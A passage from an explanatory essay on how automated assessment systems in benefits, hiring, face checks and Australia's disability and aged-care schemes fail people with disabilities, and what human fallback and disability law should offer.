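Suppose 1,500 of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly applicants have a disability, and they have 300 different disabilities or combinations of disabilities, with an average of five people for each. Even if the model decides all five cases correctly, its true error rate for people like them could be as high as 45%. If only two of the five disclose their disability, the office can rule out only error rates above 78%. A model that gets all five wrong and everyone else right is still 99.7% accurate for applicants with disabilities, so testing them as one group would not reveal the problem.

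People have good reasons not to disclose a disability. Some fear that an employer or official will hold it against them, some have no diagnosis, and some don't think of themselves as disabled.

A person's needs can also change from day to day. Suppose a woman needs one hour of help on a good day and nine on a bad day, and five days a week are good. She needs 5 × 1 + 2 × 9 = 23 hours a week. An assessor who visits once and multiplies that day's hours by seven will get the total wrong, giving her 7 hours if the day was good and 63 if it was bad.

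An assessor's visit can make the person being assessed ill. Emerge Australia's *Submission on NDIS Access Changes* (2026) concerns people with long COVID and ME/CFS, a long-term illness in which minor physical or mental effort can cause a delayed and prolonged collapse. An assessor could watch such a person manage a two-hour interview, then leave before the effects appear.

### The wheelchair test

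In *We Count*, a talk given during the COVID-19 pandemic, Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University in Canada tells a story about more data making things worse. In 2015, she tested several models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She used an unusual case, a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards and moves erratically but gets where she is going. Every model would have driven on and run her over.

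The developers told Treviranus to come back when they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the newer models' output was still to run her friend over, with greater confidence than before. According to Treviranus, the additional data had trained the models to predict that people in wheelchairs move forward.

A simple formula shows how this could happen. If all n wheelchair users in the training data moved in the direction they faced, one standard estimate of the chance that the next one will too is

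(n + 1) / (n + 2)

The estimated probability that a wheelchair will move in the direction it faces is 92% after 10 examples and 99.9% after 1,000. The estimate is reasonable for most wheelchair users, but each new example makes it less accurate for her friend. A vehicle that tracked the chair's motion, rather than predicting it from the direction the chair faced, might have done better.

This account of the test is Treviranus's own. In the talk, she didn't name the developers or give the confidence figures, so nobody can repeat the test from her description, and it is weak evidence about driverless cars in 2026. But the same mechanism produced the benefits office model's high confidence about the applicant with 156 payslips.

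Treviranus argues that the usual checks for bias can't solve this because they compare a defined group with everyone else. People with disabilities have no common identifier in the data and are alike in their distance from the average. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, for example, requires audits by sex, race and ethnicity but not by disability.

Her own experiment, which she calls the "lawnmower of justice", removes many of the most typical examples so that a model has to learn from the others. She reports that this helps systems adapt to the unexpected, but gives no measurements. Suppose a sample has 49,000 ordinary applications and 1,000 unusual ones. Discarding 48,000 of the ordinary ones would raise the unusual share from 2% to 50%. That should help people with rare disabilities that appear in the sample, but not people whose disabilities are missing from it.

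### When the sensor fails

Software sometimes fails before it has anything to assess. A typical face check detects a face in the picture, prompts the person to blink or turn to prove that she is present, and compares her face with a photograph on file. Someone with a facial difference may fail the detection step, someone who can't blink may fail the presence test, and someone who has had surgery that changed her face may fail the comparison.

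In October 2025, Wired reported that the system at a Connecticut licensing office kept rejecting Autumn Gardiner's photograph when she went there to change her name after getting married. Gardiner has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the muscles of the face. Face Equality International, an alliance of charities, estimates that about 100 million people worldwide have a facial difference, but nobody knows how many of them fail face checks.

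Accuracy figures can leave out people with disabilities whom the system can't assess. Suppose 1,000 people try a face check, and the software can't find a face in 20 of the pictures but correctly matches 970 of the other 980. The vendor could report that 99% of comparisons were correct, although 3% of the people who tried the check failed it. Buyers should ask how many people complete the whole process.

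Speech recognition has a similar problem with deaf people's speech and with dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand. *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Jordan Green and colleagues, 2021) tested speech recognition on 432 people with a wide range of speech impairments, who had each recorded at least 300 short phrases. A model trained on typical speech had a median word error rate of 31%. Models adapted to each speaker reduced this to 4.6%.

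If errors fell at random, the first model would get a ten-word sentence entirely right about 2% of the time, and the adapted models about 62%. Speech software has improved since 2021, so current products probably make fewer errors. The benefit of adapting a model to one person is the more lasting result, but callers usually can't use their own trained model on an agency's phone line.

The adapted models also transcribed moderately and severely impaired speech more accurately than human transcribers did. A human operator is therefore not always a good fallback for someone whose speech the software can't recognize. It may help if the operator accepts typed answers or speech from the person's own device.

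### When the proxy fails

A system can also record someone accurately and still measure the wrong thing. Employers can't observe in advance how well an applicant will do a job, so they use a proxy that is easier to measure and usually correlates with job performance. Speed on a test is a common proxy.

Suppose a bookkeeping test has 40 questions, a 20-minute limit and a pass mark of 27. A blind applicant needs 45 seconds per question because her screen reader reads each one aloud. She gets through 26 questions and answers 25 correctly (96%), but the software rejects her. A sighted applicant answers all 40, gets 28 right (70%) and passes. With 30 minutes, the blind applicant would have finished and probably scored about 38.

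An employer could reasonably keep the time limit on an automated assessment if the job required speed, as an emergency dispatcher's does. For a bookkeeping job, the limit mostly measures how quickly a person can read a screen.

Automated video interviews add another proxy, the way a person talks. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint on behalf of an Indigenous and deaf woman who had applied for a promotion at Intuit, a software company. The complaint was against Intuit and HireVue, which sells video interviewing software. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning for the automated interview, then rejected her with feedback advising her to practice "active listening".

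Both companies denied the allegations. HireVue said that Intuit hadn't used its AI-based assessment in the process, so the complaint doesn't establish that an algorithm scored her speech. But if the refusal happened as she describes, she had to answer questions she couldn't reliably hear, which would have put her at a disadvantage whether a person or an algorithm scored her answers.

Kyle Behm was rejected for the same reason as the bookkeeper. Employers treated signs of his bipolar disorder in a personality test as evidence of how he would do the job.

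### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Some automated assessments have no category that fits the person being assessed. Arkansas used to let nurses decide how many hours of home care each person received through Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. In 2016, it began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a fixed set of questions, and the group determined the hours. Nurses still visited, but they couldn't change the result.

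Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy incorrectly and given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. It also described an assessor who recorded that a man had no foot problems because he had no foot. This was literally true, but the form had no way to record what the missing foot meant for his care.

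People who had lost hours sued. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from applying the algorithm to them. In 2018, a lower court struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state hadn't given the public proper notice. Neither ruling decided how many hours someone like Dobbs should get.

Idaho used a formula to set individual budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities, and some of those budgets fell sharply. The state first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the ACLU obtained it, the group's experts found that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records as unreliable and built the formula on the rest.

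In March 2016, a federal judge ruled that Idaho had denied these people due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. The tool was too unreliable, and the notices and appeals were too weak to correct its errors. Both problems mattered because better notices alone would not have fixed the tool's numbers, and even a better formula would have been wrong for some people.

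### Australia's computed plans

Australia is about to use a standard method to set budgets for people in its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disability support. It is still partly unsettled whether staff and judges can depart from the result.

The new process begins with an interview, in which a trained assessor will ask about 12 areas of life, such as mobility and communication, using a modified version of the I-CAN tool. Some people will also need one or more of 23 specialized assessments. Rules will then convert the answers into a funding amount. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), a consultation paper from August, gives April 2027 as the start date for adults and says everyone should have moved to the new process by December 2030. The agency that runs the scheme was still testing the calculation, and the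 department planned to publish draft rules later in 2026.

Under the current system, participants rely heavily on reports from their own health professionals. SBS reported that interviews of one to three hours would increasingly replace those reports. Amaze (2026), an autism organization, objects that nobody has tested the new tool's validity or accessibility with autistic people.

The NDIS promises that trained staff, "not automated systems", will approve plans. But Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, understood that staff would have no discretion to change the computed plan under the planned model, and that an assessor could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs.

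The August paper is consistent with this reading. An agency official, called a delegate, reviews the assessment and budget and decides whether a replacement assessment is needed, in circumstances that the rules will specify. The paper doesn't describe a general power for the delegate to set a different amount.

The Administrative Review Tribunal's powers are less clear. A staff briefing reported by Guardian Australia said the tribunal would lose the authority to change a plan or restore funding, and could only send the case back for another assessment. It also said staff would not have to consider independent medical evidence. However, the department's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning* (2026), published afterwards, says the tribunal keeps its role and has the same powers as the original decision maker. It says the tribunal can check whether the assessment captured the person's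 needs and whether the official applied the budget rules correctly, and can arrange a full or partial replacement assessment.

Even on the department's account, the tribunal has to apply the same budget rules. It can correct a wrong input or calculation, but apparently can't conclude that the correct calculation gives this person too little. Suppose the rules fund a kind of behavior support at $5,000, $10,000 or $20,000, and a man with unusual circumstances needs $27,000 worth. Even if the tribunal corrected every error in his assessment, he could still get only $20,000.

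The rules will allow adjustments for conditions such as living in a remote area, and most people should be able to move money among many kinds of support. That flexibility would help the woman with five good days and two bad ones, because she could save hours for when she needs them, if her total budget was right.

### What Australian software may decide alone

A separate law, which Parliament passed on August 19, 2026, authorizes the NDIS to automate some decisions entirely. For now these are mainly decisions on payment claims, and the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. The department's *Revised explanatory memorandum* (2026) explains that the law doesn't list the provisions on the new assessments and budgets, because the government hasn't decided whether or how to automate them. The minister could add them later, and Parliament could reject the addition.

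The law comes close to requiring software to abstain from cases its rules don't cover. Before software can make a decision that involves judgment, the agency's chief executive must write down objective circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no. A case that fits none of them goes to a person. For example, software might approve an inexpensive item of equipment if it is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan, and refer any other request to staff.

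This protects people whose circumstances the software can detect as unfamiliar, but not someone who fits a listed circumstance for an unusual reason. According to the memorandum, software would reject claims that exceed a participant's funding limit, and a person would decide whether to pay more because someone has defrauded the participant. But the software may detect only that the money has run out, so the participant has to know to mention the fraud.

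Brennan and colleagues also objected that, in the bill as introduced, only the chief executive could replace a wrong automated decision, and couldn't delegate the job. If software decided half of the daily claims and got one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have to make 33 corrections every day. According to the memorandum, people keep any review rights they would have had if a person had made the decision, but gain no new ones. In its *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia had asked Parliament to prohibit all automated decisions in the scheme. Instead, an independent review in 2029 must examine how the changes affect rights to review and appeal, according to the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

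The law also gives the agency 90 days to decide whether to reassess a plan after a participant's needs change (NDIS, 2026). According to the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), if the agency doesn't answer in that time, the request counts as refused and the participant can seek a review. That is better than waiting indefinitely, but someone who has lost the use of her hands could wait three months before she can appeal.

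### Assessors who can change only the inputs

Since November 2025, assessors in Australia's aged-care system have entered information about an older person's health and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm has set her level of funding. The assessors can't override the result. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that assessors were promised an override in early guidance, but the department removed it before launch.

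People asked for 989 reviews in roughly the first seven months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly rate rose about tenfold, though publicity or a change in the number of assessments could explain part of the rise. By early June, the department had finalized 606 requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, which is 59% of those two groups combined. People withdrew another 215 requests, and the department found that 102 more had no legal standing.

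In June 2026, the government created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress very quickly, because the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. People who have another disease that progresses as fast, or who are still waiting for a diagnosis, face the same problem but have no such route.

*Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the minister promised human oversight of contested results. The government has since added an escalation route for complex cases, but the algorithm still determines the final result. According to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*, assessors can reopen and amend an assessment instead of overruling the tool.

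Letting assessors amend the answers is a poor substitute for letting them override the result. If an assessor forgot to record that a woman falls every week, amending the answers is the right correction. But if the answers are accurate and the result is still too low, he has to leave her with too little help or look for answers that will produce more. Exaggerating her difficulty with stairs may get her the right help, but it makes her file false. Her next assessor may think she has improved, and anyone who uses the records to improve the tool will wrongly conclude that the tool assessed her correctly.

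### What disability law adds

Laws on automated decisions mostly give people rights after software has decided. Disability law can require an organization to change the process beforehand, and it applies whether a person or a machine decides.

In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 covers employers with at least 15 employees, state and local governments, and most businesses that serve the public. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 covers federal agencies and organizations that receive federal money. An employer must provide reasonable accommodation unless it would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. A public agency must make reasonable modifications to its procedures unless they would fundamentally alter its service.

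Under another ADA rule, which fits automated tests well, an employer must choose and give a test so that it measures the relevant skill and not the applicant's impaired senses, hands or speech, unless the test is meant to measure those. The blind bookkeeper could ask for more time under this rule. An employer also can't use a test that screens out people with disabilities unless the test is related to the job and necessary for the business.

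A claim for accommodation doesn't require statistics. Someone with a very rare condition could never prove that a tool treats people like her worse on average, because the data may include nobody else like her. She can still show that the test, as it was given to her, didn't measure what she can do.

A weakness of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) is that an applicant usually has to ask for an alternative, and she has no reason to ask if she doesn't know that software will measure her pauses. In May 2022, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ADA in employment, published guidance that encouraged employers to tell applicants what a tool measures and how. It removed the guidance from its website in January 2025. The statute hasn't changed, but employers have lost a clear explanation of how it applies to software.

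Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, developed *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) to address this problem. The standard sets requirements for organizations that build, buy or use AI. Under the standard, people with disabilities should take part at every stage, from deciding whether to use a system to monitoring it. It also treats statistical discrimination as a separate risk, even when the training data are unbiased. Statistical discrimination is the tendency of systems built on averages to fail people who are far from those averages.

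The standard's most useful idea for fallback is the equivalent alternative. A person with a disability should be able to have a human who understands disability in the relevant field make or supervise the decision. This alternative should be comparable in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. An organization that replaces human decision makers with AI should therefore keep some people who still know how to make those decisions. The standard is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations, so a person refused an equivalent alternative would generally have to rely on human rights law.

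### What fallback must offer

If a person fails an automated assessment because they lack an ability, the fallback route must not require that same ability. A telephone line helps a man who can't complete an online form because of his eyesight, but not a deaf woman whose video interview failed. A benefits office needs several routes, such as text, telephone, a counter and a home visit, and should let a relative or advocate act for the applicant. It should offer these routes without waiting to be asked. After two failed face checks, for example, the screen could offer an appointment with a member of staff instead of asking the applicant to try a third time.

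The route to human review should not require a diagnosis. A rare disease can take years to identify, and a diagnosis often reveals little about what someone can do. Emerge Australia notes that no single specialist sees the whole illness in ME/CFS, so several doctors and therapists may each hold part of the evidence. Asking for proof also intrudes on privacy. Treviranus describes people who must request special treatment as bartering their privacy for a service, and someone with very unusual needs is easy to identify even after an organization removes her name.

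The office could ask "Which part of this process won't work for you?" and act on the answer without checking everyone's medical history. It may still need medical evidence to decide the claim itself, but not to decide whether someone can talk to a person. People without disabilities would gain little from using this route if it applied the same eligibility rules at the same speed, though managers may worry that they will use it.

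Accommodation has to come before the decision wherever possible. A deaf applicant needs captions during the interview so that she can answer the questions. If she gets them only at the appeal, she can explain why she couldn't answer, but the reviewer may already have seen a low score and have trouble ignoring it. To provide accommodation in time, the office has to describe each step in advance, including how long it takes, what it measures and which abilities it assumes.

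The reviewer must be able to weigh individual evidence and write a different result. The woman with good and bad days could keep a diary for four weeks. If it recorded 20 good days and 8 bad ones, her need would be

(20 × 1 + 8 × 9) / 4 = 23 hours a week

A reviewer would miss this if they had to repeat the standard interview, or if they could accept the diary but had to enter it in a form that covers only a typical day.

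Finally, using the route must not count against her. The Law School Admission Council, which runs the US law school entrance test, used to flag the scores of people who had received extra time because of a disability. The flag revealed the disability to law schools and suggested the score was worth less. In 2014, the council agreed to stop and to pay $7.73 million, mostly to people who had requested accommodations. An employer's software could do the same less openly, for instance by treating "completed by telephone" as a sign of low motivation.

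Delay also penalizes applicants who need a human review. If software pays most applicants within a day and a reviewer needs two weeks, the office should at least backdate the payments, and pay provisionally where the applicant is likely enough to qualify. Under Australia's planned transition, a participant's current plan stays in place until the agency approves her new one, so a slow first assessment won't leave her without support.

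### A slower, second-class channel

A separate route for unusual cases can easily become a worse one. The benefits office's novelty check makes most unusual applicants wait for a reviewer, while most ordinary applicants don't have to. If many of the unusual applicants have disabilities, the office has built a service that is slower for people with disabilities, even if every reviewer is excellent.

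A specialist desk could make this worse. Suppose the office sets aside a tenth of its review team for applicants with disabilities, and they make up a tenth of the cases. By the same queue formula as before, the average time to a decision is

| Arrangement | Cases a month | Capacity a month | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared queue | 550 | 600 | 14 hours |
| Separate disability desk | 55 | 60 | 6 days |

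Both teams are equally busy, but the small one takes ten times as long because it has less spare capacity to handle a bad week. The office would do better to keep one queue, train every reviewer in accommodation, and have a few specialists they can consult. The ADA's rules for public agencies support this approach. An agency may offer a separate program when that is necessary to serve people with disabilities as effectively as others, but it can't use that program as a reason to exclude someone from the ordinary one.

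This objection is strong enough that the office should publish waiting times for each route, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to software. For the blind bookkeeper, a fast automated refusal is no better than a slow one. Gardiner's alternative to waiting in a queue was a machine that couldn't detect her face.

### An excuse for poor design

If staff will deal with the people a face check rejects, a manager has less reason to buy a better one. The failures then continue, and those people have to explain themselves every time. Treviranus would rather designers start with people whose needs are furthest from the average, and argues that systems built this way last longer because they adapt better to change. She supports this with her experience rather than comparative figures, but the claim is plausible for something like a time limit, which an employer can often remove for everyone.

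An office should use fallback requests to find and fix faults in its automated system. If 30 people a month report that the form times out before they can finish, the office should lengthen the session rather than have caseworkers spend 30 hours a month typing in answers. It can record whether each use of fallback resulted from a fault it could fix or a circumstance that calls for judgment, and set a deadline for fixing the faults.

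No redesign will remove the second kind, because even a perfectly accessible form can't have a question for every combination of body, home and job. The amputee whom the Arkansas assessor recorded as having "no foot problems" would have needed a person who understood why that answer was wrong.

### Biased assessors

Human review also exposes people with disabilities to human prejudice. *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health Care* (Iezzoni et al., 2021) surveyed 714 US physicians. About 82% thought that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than other people, though many people with disabilities say this is not true of them. Only 41% were very confident that they could give patients with disabilities equally good care. An assessor with such views might underestimate what an applicant can do at work. Another might doubt a woman with ME/CFS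 because she looks well.

The Australian department has justified standard tools by blaming inconsistent decisions and more disputes on the lack of a standard way to record people's needs. Brennan and colleagues report that in 2024–25 new NDIS appeals rose by 77%, and that 73% of appeals ended with a changed decision. They cite these figures as evidence that the tribunal is an essential safeguard. The figures are equally evidence that the agency's existing decisions, which depended heavily on staff judgment, were often poor, although the people who appealed weren't a random sample.

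A standard assessment can reduce the influence of an official's mood or sympathies, and most people probably benefit from that. It becomes harmful when it doesn't fit a person and nobody can correct the result. An agency could use the assessment's result as a starting point, let a trained reviewer depart from it if they give written reasons, and allow appeals against both the original result and the reviewer's decision.

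The office would then have to check its reviewers. It could give two of them the same 20 files, with names and photographs removed, and compare the hours of support they award. If one awards an average of 20 hours and the other 30, an applicant's care depends on who reviews her file, and the office has a training problem that checking the formula alone would not reveal. Some of the files should describe people whose needs vary from day to day, and people with disabilities should help write them.
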